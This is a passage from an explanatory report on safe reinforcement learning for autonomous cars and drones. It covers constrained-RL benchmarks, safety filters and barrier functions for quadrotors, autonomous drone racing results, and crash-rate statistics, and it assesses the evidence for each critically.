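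| Algorithm | Waymo | nuPlan | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 2.13 → 0.86 | 2.12 → 2.63 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 2.85 → 1.61 | 3.49 → 1.45 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 9.70 → 3.25 | 2.95 → 5.43 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 2.50 → 4.56 | 7.61 → 3.81 |
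| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 3.23 → 1.79 | 2.22 → 2.68 |

The cost fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons, but the reward also rose in only 5 of those 13. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, was the only algorithm whose cost fell in every column. On Waymo scenes its reward also rose, from 65 to 81. In the other three columns its reward fell and it reached its destination less often, so its safety gains there came partly from making less progress.

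Policies transferred better from Waymo scenes to nuPlan than from nuPlan to Waymo. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that this is because the Waymo scenes are more varied, with an average of 85 vehicles against 52 in nuPlan. The paper reports many of the differences as statistically significant, but its tests compare scenes, and with only four training runs per method, another run could change the ranking. All the policies were far less safe than the recorded human drivers, whose average cost was 0.16 on Waymo scenes and 0.07 on nuPlan.

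The forecast helped more clearly when the researchers added random noise to the simulated laser sensor. Without the forecast, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, but it stayed below 3 with the forecast. Random noise is a mild test, however, because a real sensor can miss a whole vehicle.

### Reinforcement learning in commercial vehicles

Companies reveal little about which parts of their driving systems use reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues tested BC-SAC only in simulation and do not say that Waymo's taxis use it. The GIGAFLOW work also took place entirely in simulation.

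According to PlusAI's post *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the company's SuperDrive system for self-driving lorries starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving and then learns from traffic created by self-play. PlusAI deliberately makes this traffic difficult, for example by ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. On the road, SuperDrive proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails checks them for collisions before the lorry follows one. This resembles the Munich safety filter, but the post does not state what Guardrails assumes about other drivers or describe any proof. PlusAI also claims that SuperDrive's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash rate.

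The best evidence from the road is still Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. That rate depends on the whole service, including the sensors, object-recognition software, planner, any safety checks and the choice of streets. A mediocre policy with an excellent safety filter could have the same crash rate as an excellent policy with no filter, so the rate cannot show whether a particular training method made the cars safer.

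To find out, a company would have to run two versions of its software that differ only in how it trained the policy, and assign them to cars at random. If the versions have a and b injury crashes per million miles, each must drive about

7.84 (a + b)/(a − b)² million miles

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Suppose a new training method reduced Waymo's rate by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.54. Each version would then need about 530 million miles, and the two together would need nearly four times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

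## Quadrotors flying among obstacles with a safety filter

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers that changes direction by tilting. Flying one between trees or people differs from driving because no lanes or traffic rules limit where obstacles can be. The drone also has to carry its own computer, and it keeps moving while that computer works. At 7 metres per second, it would travel 3.3 metres in the 473 milliseconds that Wang and Althoff's Munich filter needed to check a plan. Drone engineers therefore tend to use simpler filters, which test only the next command against a formula. Some of these filters come with a mathematical proof, and their developers describe the result as guaranteed safety.

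### NavRL and velocity obstacles

In *NavRL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University trained a policy to reach a destination while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. They used PPO, the algorithm behind the Interstate 24 and GIGAFLOW policies, with 1,024 simulated quadrotors learning at once. Training took about ten hours on one graphics card. The simulated forest measured 50 by 50 metres and held 350 fixed obstacles. Training began with 60 moving obstacles, and 20 more were added each time the policy completed more than 80% of its flights without a collision. With 100 moving obstacles, the success rate reached 81%, compared with 62% for a policy trained for the same time without the gradual increase.

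Other software turns the camera images into a map of fixed obstacles and a list of moving ones. The policy receives distances measured in that map, along with the position, size and velocity of the nearest moving objects. Distances look much the same in simulation as in the real world, so using them instead of images narrows the simulation-to-reality gap. The policy outputs a velocity of up to 2 metres per second in each direction. Its reward includes a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights, because the drone could otherwise avoid the obstacles by flying over them.

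A filter then checks the velocity using velocity obstacles, a method from the 1990s. The velocity obstacle of a pillar is the set of velocities that would make the drone hit the pillar within a given time. If the pillar's centre is 4 metres ahead, and the radius of the drone, the radius of the pillar and a safety margin add up to 1 metre, any course within 14.5° of the centre (the angle whose sine is 1/4) leads to a collision. A drone flying straight at the pillar at 2 metres per second can avoid the pillar by changing its velocity by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 metres per second, which turns it 14.5° and barely slows it. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the drone at 1 metre per second, the closing speed is 3 metres per second, and the smallest sufficient change is 0.75 metres per second.

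The filter works as follows:

1. If the policy's velocity lies outside every velocity obstacle, the drone flies it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the filter finds the smallest change that would escape each velocity obstacle involved.
3. For each of these changes, it draws a boundary at right angles to the change and forbids all velocities on the near side.
4. It picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the policy chose, within the drone's speed limits.

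Straight boundaries make the calculation fast, but they rule out some safe velocities, such as those that would take the drone around the other side of the pillar. With many obstacles, the boundaries can rule out every velocity, and Xu and colleagues do not describe what the drone does in that case.

They tested the policy in simulation with and without the filter, in 20 flights per setting, and compared it with ViGO, a conventional planner for moving obstacles. The table shows the average number of collisions per flight.

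| Obstacles | ViGO | Policy alone | Policy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving | 3.15 | 2.70 | 0.85 |
| Both | 4.40 | 4.60 | 2.10 |

The filter clearly helped with moving obstacles, where collisions fell from 54 to 17 over the 20 flights. With fixed obstacles, the drop from 19 to 13 could easily be chance, and another conventional planner did better, with 0.45 collisions per flight. With both kinds of obstacle, the filtered drone still hit something about twice per flight. Xu and colleagues say they made these courses much harder than real surroundings, so collisions there do not prove the system unsafe. They offer no safety proof for the filter. It predicts each obstacle's path from its present velocity, so a pedestrian who turns can walk into a drone whose motion the filter has just judged safe. A real drone also needs time to reach a new velocity.

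### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can come with a proof. In its simplest form, it limits how fast the drone may approach an obstacle. Let h be the distance to the obstacle beyond a required minimum, and let h′ be the rate at which h changes. The filter requires

h′ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the drone is 4 metres from a tree and the minimum is 1 metre, h is 3. With α = 1 per second, h may shrink by at most 3 metres per second, so that is the highest permitted approach speed. At 2 metres from the tree the limit is 1 metre per second, and at the minimum distance it is zero. Flying past the tree or away from it is always allowed.

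If a drone always approaches at the limit, h = 3e^(−t) after t seconds. That is 1.1 metres after one second and 0.4 metres after two, and it never reaches zero. A drone that obeys the rule can't get closer than that, whatever its policy does.

A larger α lets the drone fly faster near obstacles but requires it to brake harder. A drone that stays at the limit approaches at αh and slows down at α²h. In the example, α = 1 requires braking at 3 m/s². Raising α to 2 doubles the permitted speed to 6 m/s but quadruples the braking to 12 m/s². To brake that hard while holding its height, a quadrotor would have to tilt by about 51°.

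Designers usually set such numbers by hand, and a good setting for one place may be bad for another. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) studies filters that must do all of a robot's obstacle avoidance, and compares a hand-tuned barrier with two learned ones in a simulated forest. When the obstacles changed to a scale the filters were not designed for, the hand-tuned barrier's success rate fell to 45%, while the learned barriers stayed at about 90%.

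### Finding the smallest correction

The filter should change the policy's command as little as possible, because the policy knows where the drone is supposed to go. Suppose the command is a velocity with 4 metres per second towards the tree and 3 metres per second sideways, and the barrier allows 3 towards the tree. The filter solves

minimise (u₁ − 4)² + (u₂ − 3)² subject to u₁ ≤ 3

where u₁ and u₂ are the corrected speeds towards the tree and sideways. The answer is 3 and 3, so the drone gives up 1 metre per second of its approach and keeps all its sideways speed. A problem of this kind, with a squared quantity to minimise and limits that are linear in the unknowns, is called a quadratic program. Each further obstacle adds one more linear limit, and small computers can solve such problems very quickly.

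A filter that makes the smallest correction can keep a drone safe but prevent it from completing its task. If the policy flies straight at a wall, the filter removes forward speed and adds no sideways speed, so the drone stops and stays there. Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, saw this with a quadratic program that combined a barrier with a condition pulling the drone towards its target. The drone easily got stuck in front of a wall because the two conditions balanced each other.

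### Filtering a high-speed policy

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, built a much faster system at Zhejiang University. Their policy takes in a small depth image, whose pixels give distances, and the drone's speed, tilt and direction to the goal. It outputs commands for thrust, tilt and heading 100 times a second. The team trained it with PPO on 1,000 simulated quadrotors. The reward measures progress along the shortest clear route to the goal, because a policy rewarded for approaching in a straight line tends to fly into dead ends. The reward also penalizes breaking the barrier condition.

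During flight, a quadratic program enforces a barrier as a hard limit. The simple condition from above does not work here, because tilt and thrust set the drone's acceleration and change its speed only gradually. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), a numerical study of such filters, describes the standard remedy, which is a high-order barrier. Designers apply the rule twice. They define g = h′ + αh, which is non-negative as long as the drone respects the speed limit, and then require g′ ≥ −αg. For α = 1 this gives

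h″ + 2h′ + h ≥ 0

For a drone flying straight at an obstacle with speed v and acceleration a, h′ is −v and h″ is −a, so the rule becomes a ≤ h − 2v. With h = 3 and v = 2, the drone must brake at 1 m/s² or more, even though it is below the speed limit of 3 m/s.

The proof holds only if the drone starts within that speed limit. Suppose it first sees the tree from 4 metres away while flying at 7 metres per second. The rule then requires braking at 11 m/s², and even a drone that follows the rule exactly crosses the 1-metre minimum after 0.75 seconds and comes within 0.3 metres of the tree. This can happen during fast flight in a forest whenever one trunk hides another.

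Zhang and colleagues apply a condition of this form to the square of the distance to the nearest obstacle point the depth camera has detected, with coefficients they tuned by trial and error. Solving the program took 0.09 milliseconds on average and at most 0.39. They tested each part of the system in eight simulated scenes that the policy had not trained in, with 50 flights per scene at each target speed. The table gives the share of successful flights.

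| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 52% | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| Reward for progress along the shortest route | 62% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| Same, with barrier penalty | 85% | 94% | 52% | 37% |
| Same, with barrier penalty and filter | 89% | 100% | 75% | 48% |

The filter helped most at 7 metres per second, where it cut the failure rate from 48% to 25%. The barrier penalty alone helped at the two lower speeds, but with it the success rate was slightly lower at 7 and 9 metres per second. The filter intervened in 13% of control steps in complex scenes, so the policy did most of the obstacle avoidance itself.

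The perfect score at 5 metres per second did not hold in a larger set of 16 scenes, where 6 of 160 flights failed. At 9 metres per second, 43% of flights in the same scenes failed. The paper counts both crashes and drones that got stuck as failures, and doesn't separate them. It suggests that getting stuck explains more of the failures at 3 metres per second, partly because the filter's corrections are large compared with the gentle commands of a slow policy.

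NavRL, one of the comparison systems, succeeded in 43% of flights at 3 metres per second and 5% at 5 metres per second. These results are limited evidence of how well NavRL flies at its intended speed, since its developers set a maximum of 2 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues also note that NavRL's training scenes were more regular than their test scenes.

### Wind and motor limits

Neither filter described so far allows explicitly for wind. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, add both wind and a limit on the drone's acceleration. Their barrier compares the approach speed v with the highest speed from which the drone could still stop in time:

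b = √(2δ(d − D)) − v

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, D is the safety distance and δ is the maximum braking deceleration. With δ = 5 m/s², D = 0.15 m and an obstacle 1 m away, the highest safe speed is 2.9 m/s. With several obstacles, the filter merges their barriers into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest barrier, so keeping this function positive keeps every barrier positive.

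To allow for wind, the filter first finds a command that would satisfy the barrier condition in still air. It then adds an acceleration away from the obstacle, which is 1 m/s² when there is only one. This is enough to offset any gust that accelerates the drone towards the obstacle by up to 1 m/s².

A stronger gust can still break the limit, but only by a bounded amount. The barrier condition lets b fall at a rate of γb³ while it is positive, and requires it to recover at that rate when it is negative. A gust of 2 m/s² leaves 1 m/s² uncancelled. If γ is 1, this equals the required recovery rate when b = −1, so the drone could approach up to 1 metre per second faster than the safe speed. Qi and colleagues prove that the drone stays inside a slightly enlarged version of the safe set, which is a weaker result than the "collision-free" in their title. The size of the enlargement depends on the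 strength of the disturbance.

The quadratic program also requires the total command, including the push, to stay within the drone's acceleration limits. These limits make the problem more realistic but can leave it without a solution. If avoiding a collision takes 6 m/s² and the drone can deliver only 5 m/s², no command satisfies both conditions. The theorem assumes that a solution exists at every moment, which Qi and colleagues do not prove.

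In 20 tests, a simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight about 2 metres long with three small spheres in the way. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no filter averaged 7 collisions in disturbed air and 2 in still air. The filtered policies had zero collisions "when outliers are excluded". Because a collision count cannot be negative, any outlier from a typical result of zero must be a run in which the drone hit something, and those are the runs that matter for a safety claim.

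The filter does clearly help during training. When Qi and colleagues used it from the start, the policies learned without any collisions. After training, they also followed the figure of eight more closely than policies that had been trained without the filter and only used it afterwards.

### Flights on real drones

All three groups also flew real quadrotors with their filters. The table lists the tests in the order of the systems above.

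| Source | Setting | Flights | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fixed obstacles and people walking towards the drone | Not stated | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four 15-metre indoor courses at 3, 5 and 7 m/s | 120 | 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | An obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s | 10 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forest, more than 35 metres at an average of 7 m/s | Not stated | None reported |
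| Qi and colleagues | Figure of eight around fixed spheres, with and without a fan | Not stated | None reported |

The indoor flights of the high-speed system are the most informative, because the team flew each combination of course and speed ten times and reported the failures. One flight failed at 5 metres per second and three failed at 7, all on the two most cluttered courses. On the hardest course at 7 metres per second, 2 of 10 flights failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56% for the true failure rate.

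The forest flight reached 7.5 metres per second, using a separate policy trained with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit. Covering 35 metres at that speed takes only about five seconds. The flight shows that this policy can cope, at least briefly, with real branches and camera noise.

Qi and colleagues tested a Crazyflie, a drone that weighs 28 grams. The figure of eight set for their simulations never requires more than about 0.36 metres per second. In the tests, cameras around the room measured the drone's position, so the tests left out the hardest part of flying in a forest, which is finding the obstacles. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a more detailed filter that models the whole chain from the turning force of the propellers to tilt, acceleration, speed and position. This filter corrects a conventional controller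 instead of a learned policy. The drone had no collisions in three flights among nine cylinders, again with room cameras tracking it.

The evidence that filters prevent crashes comes entirely from simulation, because none of the three groups that filtered a learned policy reports real flights with the filter switched off. Their real flights show only that the complete systems can work.

### What the guarantee leaves out

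A quarter of the simulated flights at 7 metres per second failed, although Zhang and colleagues write that their filter moves the policy's commands into a "provably safe set". Some of these drones may have got stuck rather than crashed, but the proof also holds only under conditions that fast flight through clutter easily breaks.

Like the Munich filter, this one cannot avoid obstacles that its sensors miss. The high-speed system succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, and Zhang and colleagues say that most failures involved obstacles approaching from the camera's blind spots. The filter also uses only the nearest obstacle point, so steering the drone away from one trunk can send it towards another, which the filter doesn't account for until it is the nearest.

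The mathematics also assumes that the drone carries out each correction instantly. The filter takes 0.09 milliseconds, a small part of the real delay, which also includes taking the image, processing it and tilting the drone. On NavRL's onboard computer, perception, policy and filter take 65 milliseconds if they run one after another. At 7 metres per second, a drone travels 0.7 metres during a total delay of a tenth of a second, which is most of the 1-metre minimum in the earlier example.

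Motor limits cause a different problem in each system. The quadratic program that Zhang and colleagues describe has no limit on acceleration, so it almost always has a solution, but the drone may be unable to accelerate as the solution requires. The program of Qi and colleagues includes this limit but may have no solution. To guarantee a solution the drone can fly, a designer would have to prove that the drone never enters a state from which its motors cannot prevent a collision, as the Munich group did for cars with the invariably safe set. This proof is much harder in a forest, where the safe speed depends on obstacles that may be hidden behind trees.

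Learning the barrier from data avoids some hand-tuning but gives up the proof of safety. Du and colleagues trained a network to act as the barrier and flew the resulting policy on a Crazyflie. The learned boundary moved closer to the obstacles' true edges during training, but the network still marked some unsafe corners as safe.

### Constrained training without a filter

A filter can also disturb the policy it protects, because it keeps sending the drone commands that the policy did not choose. For this reason, *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) handles safety entirely during training, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost counts collisions and also grows as the drone comes within a set distance of an obstacle. Training aims to keep the average cost per step below a limit.

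The policy steers with a very sparse laser sensor, which measures 144 distances of up to 4 metres. The team tested it in a simulated forest of 40 by 40 metres. The table shows the share of flights that reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with improved processing of the laser data | 87% | 70% | 66% |
| Same, with the cost limit | 97% | 91% | 87% |
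| Same, with obstacle numbers raised in stages | 97% | 95% | 95% |

The cost limit cut failures by more than half at every density. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test flights per setting. That would be enough to make the improvements convincing within the simulator.

However, the drone still failed in about one flight in twenty in the densest forest, and a limit on average cost can permit such failures. In Qi and colleagues' comparison test, a policy trained in a similar way also collided repeatedly. A designer can add a filter to a policy trained like this, and the high-speed system combines a softer version of the same idea, the barrier penalty, with a filter.

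Zhang, Gao and colleagues also tested maximum speeds of up to 11 metres per second. Success stayed at around 94% or higher in most settings, but dropped noticeably above 8 metres per second in the densest forest. At 11 metres per second, a drone that didn't brake would reach an obstacle 0.36 seconds after first detecting it, and it would need to brake at 15 m/s² to stop in time. The paper gives the maximum speeds but not the actual ones, so the policy may have succeeded partly by keeping the drone well below the maximum. The team reports no real flights and leaves sensor noise to future work.

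## Drone racing without a safety guarantee

Racing drones fly much faster than the filtered drones in the previous section, and nothing checks their commands for safety. Human pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera, and steer by remote control through a course of gates at more than 100 km/h. Crashes are common and nobody stands on the track, so researchers can fly a learned policy close to the limits of the hardware and see what goes wrong.

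*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and Intel that raced three human champions. Before the races, the team measured how its simulator differed from the real drone and built those differences into the training.

### Perception, policy and reward

Swift's perception system estimates where the drone is by combining two methods:

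- Visual-inertial odometry follows how the camera image changes and combines this with measured acceleration and rotation. It updates 100 times a second, but its errors accumulate. If it overestimates distances by 1%, it is 0.75 metres out after one 75-metre lap.
- A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the image. Swift has a map of the track, so it can calculate its position from where the corners appear. This estimate doesn't drift, but it is slower and needs a gate in view.

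A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, gives more weight to the more certain estimate. Suppose the estimate from odometry is that the drone is 0.5 metres left of a gate's centre, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the estimate from the gate corners is 0.1 metres left, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The corner estimate gets a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.9, so the combined estimate is 0.14 metres left of centre.

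The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. Its 31 inputs describe the drone's estimated position, velocity and tilt, the four corners of the next gate, and the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give. The team trained it with PPO on 100 simulated drones, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward at each step is

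r = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴) + r_cmd − r_crash

Here dₜ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, so the first term rewards progress. The angle δ lies between the camera's direction and the gate, and λ₃ is negative, so the second term rewards keeping the gate in view. Because of the fourth power, looking 10° away barely reduces this reward, while looking 60° away reduces it a lot. The third term encourages smooth commands. The last term is a penalty of 5 for hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space, either of which also ends the run. A drone that crashes loses the reward for any further progress, so it has no reason to crash early the way the first Interstate 24 controller did.

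### Measuring the simulator's errors

Kaufmann and colleagues found that a policy trained purely in simulation performs poorly on the real drone, for two main reasons. The real drone moves differently from the simulated one, and its estimates of its own position are noisy. They corrected the simulator as follows:

1. They trained a first policy in the simulator.
2. They flew it on the real track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the room, told the policy exactly where the drone was.
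3. They compared the motion-capture data with the drone's own estimates to find the perception errors, and the real accelerations with the simulated ones to find the errors in the dynamics.
4. They fitted a statistical model to each set of errors and added both models to the simulator.
5. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as before.
6. They raced the new policy using only the sensors on the drone.

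The simulator's errors in the drone's dynamics were largely repeatable, so a simple model was enough to correct them. For each simulated state and thrust, the model finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and applies their average error. If the real drone accelerated on average 1.5 m/s² less than predicted at those moments, the simulator subtracts 1.5 m/s² from its predicted acceleration.

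The perception errors were more random. The team modelled them with Gaussian processes, which generate random curves that resemble the recorded errors. In one simulated flight, the position estimate might drift 0.3 metres to the left during a dive, and in the next, to the right. A real drift can last long enough to steer the drone into a gate. Ordinary random noise would not reproduce this effect well because it changes at every step and largely averages out.

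A second round of measurement and training made almost no difference. It changed the lap time by about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres.

This correction needs little data but applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. Kaufmann and colleagues say the errors depend on the surroundings, the drone, the track and the sensors. Fifty seconds of flight also reveal little about rare faults. If a sensor fails once an hour on average, there is a 99% chance that the recordings contain no failure.

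### Training without the fitted errors

The team compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives:

- a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator;
- a policy trained with domain randomisation, which varies the drone's properties and measurements at random so that the policy learns to cope with many different drones;
- a conventional controller that follows a precomputed fastest path.

With simple dynamics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, Swift and the three alternatives all completed the track, and the conventional controller was the fastest. When the team added realistic aerodynamics, noisy position estimates or both, none of the three alternatives completed a lap. Swift completed the track every time and was only slightly slower.

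This test favoured Swift because its noise came from the model Swift had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, and they gave the alternatives the same noise model in another test with simple dynamics. All the alternatives improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The results are good evidence that realistic errors matter in training, though they don't show that modelling those errors from real flights is the only way to prepare a policy for them.

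### Races against three champions

Autonomous drones had long been much slower than human pilots. According to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), the winner of a 2016 competition passed 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds. In 2019, the best autonomous drone needed 11 seconds for a course that a professional pilot flew in 6.

Swift's races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The three champions practised on the track for a week and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power. Each race was three laps through seven gates.

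| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League champion | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. It won 15 of the 17 races that it did not lose to a collision.

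Swift's lap times are stronger evidence than its overall record that it was the better racer. If the competitors were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five. Over more than 300 laps per competitor, Swift had a lower average time and its times varied less. Human pilots sometimes slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time.

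Swift also reacted faster, taking 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220.

### Racing with crashes allowed

A crash in these races could break an 870-gram drone but endangered nobody, so the team could do without a safety filter. A filter has to keep some thrust in reserve for avoiding collisions, whereas the fastest lap uses nearly all the available thrust. Racing also requires the drone to fly very close to obstacles. The gates at the later races in Abu Dhabi have openings 1.5 metres wide, so even a drone in the exact centre is only 0.75 metres from the frame. A filter with the 1-metre minimum distance from the previous section's example would prevent the drone from passing through.

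Repeated attempts make risky flying even more attractive. When only the fastest time counts, a policy that crashes in half its flights has a 97% chance of completing at least one of five attempts without crashing. The same policy would be useless for a delivery drone.

Swift can fail in some conditions that human pilots handle easily. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, but Swift's training did not include recovering from a crash. Its perception system also depends on the track looking as it did in training. NEDO, a Japanese research agency, gives an overly bright room as an example of a change the drone could not handle. In Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology lists wind, poorly defined gates and other drones as further difficulties.

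### The Delft team's win in 2025

De Croon's own group entered a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, organised by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's system. *Science Robotics* has since published the work, according to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

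The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. The Delft team therefore could not measure its perception errors as Kaufmann and colleagues had. Instead, it used the gates to correct for shifts in the camera. Impacts and repairs kept changing the camera's angle, and a 2° error makes a gate 10 metres away appear 0.35 metres out of place. After a crash or repair, the team flew the drone around the track with one of its safer policies. A program then calculated where the gates should have appeared in the images and adjusted the assumed camera angles to bring the calculated positions closer to the recorded ones.

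For the dynamics, the team used domain randomisation around values fitted to high-speed flight data. The policy, a network with three layers of 64 units, sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Training varied the coefficient that determines thrust by up to 50% for M23, the most reliable policy, but by only 15% for M16, the fastest. A policy that has to cope with much weaker thrust must leave more room for each turn, so it flies more slowly. The designers also gave M23 no extra reward for progress beyond 10 metres per second. (Each policy's name gives its best time for two laps in whole seconds.)

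M16 completed two laps of 11 gates in 16.56 seconds. The drone reached 28.2 metres per second, nearly four times the top speed of the filtered forest flight in the previous section. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system, which reached 12 metres per second in the main time trial and still finished on the podium in several categories.

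The Delft drone then won a knockout tournament against human world champions. The published results list no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for the Delft drone in the final. They do list times for both pilots in the race between the losing semi-finalists, so a missing time probably means that a drone did not finish. The Delft drone was clearly fast, but it won partly because its opponents' drones crashed too.

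The drone could not detect its competitors, so when it caught up with slower ones in a race with four autonomous drones, it flew into one of them. It came third. TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, won the race, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*.

### What the simulator failed to predict

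Bahnam and colleagues also flew each policy 100 times in simulation. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were poor predictors of real crashes. All the policies completed roughly 90% of their simulated flights. M17, which won the time trial, completed 5 of its 7 real flights.

Both of M17's crashes had a cause the simulator did not include. Hard turns and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity, and its readings became badly wrong. An error of 50 m/s² lasting a fifth of a second makes the estimated speed wrong by 10 m/s and the estimated position wrong by 1 m, enough to miss a gate.

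The team added a check that compares the measured acceleration with the acceleration predicted by its model of the drone. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the system uses the prediction. M17 had completed 2 of 4 flights without this check and completed all 3 with it. Three flights are weak evidence, since a policy that still crashed half the time would complete all three one time in eight. The recordings of the failed flights are better evidence, because when the team ran the new method on that data, it tracked the drone correctly all the way into the gate.

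In ten recorded flights, interference from a loose camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but crashed in the flight with 75% corrupted, after flying more than 25 metres without a usable image. It crashed in another flight when the camera failed completely.

Racing therefore shows that a policy can transfer well from simulation to a real drone, even at very high speed. The drone's speed depends mostly on physics that the simulator represents well, but crashes often come from sensor faults that nobody thought to simulate. A developer who relied on simulated crash rates would have expected M17 to be about as safe as M23.

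### The 2026 races

The second Abu Dhabi championship took place on 21 and 22 January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, and Delft's team came second at 12.832. Delft won the main multi-drone race, nine months after its collision.

This time a human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in the best-of-nine final between people and machines (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 before the last race, in which the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover. A TII researcher told the newspaper that Kim's drone had also gone down but was able to carry on. She said that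 unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb the sensors and cause a loss of control. The weaknesses that Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023 were therefore still deciding races.

Khaleej Times also describes a race between four autonomous drones in which only one completed the track. Two hit gates almost at once, and a third spiralled off course.

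The American defence company Anduril has organised another competition for autonomous drones, the AI Grand Prix. According to Bug's *Anduril postavio izazov*, the final in Ohio is scheduled for November.

### Crash rates and flight near people

The table collects the published failure rates, with 95% confidence intervals that treat the flights as independent.

| Flights | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
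|---|---|---|---|
| Swift against human champions, 2022 | 8 of 25 | 32% | 15% to 54% |
| Delft's M17, 2025 | 2 of 7 | 29% | 4% to 71% |
| Delft's M23, 2025 | 5 of 43 | 12% | 4% to 25% |

Swift's figure counts only the races it lost through a collision, so it may understate how often Swift crashed. A drone could crash and still win if its opponent also crashed after covering less of the track.

Bahnam and colleagues say that most of M23's failures came from development work or hardware faults. The cause matters when judging the policy, but a falling drone is equally dangerous to a bystander whatever the cause. Each M23 flight took about 23 seconds, so five failures in 43 flights is roughly one every three minutes in the air. Delft's drone weighs 966 grams, and at top speed it would hit a person with the same energy as if it had dropped from 41 metres.

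Racing pilots take risks they would not take near a crowd, so matching human champions is not evidence that a drone is safe. A fair human baseline would be the crash rate of careful pilots working around people.

These policies would not be safe near people even if they crashed into gates less often, because their inputs describe only the drone and the gates. If someone walked onto the track without hiding a gate from the camera, the inputs would not change, so the drone would not change course to avoid them.

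## ACAS Xu: collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft

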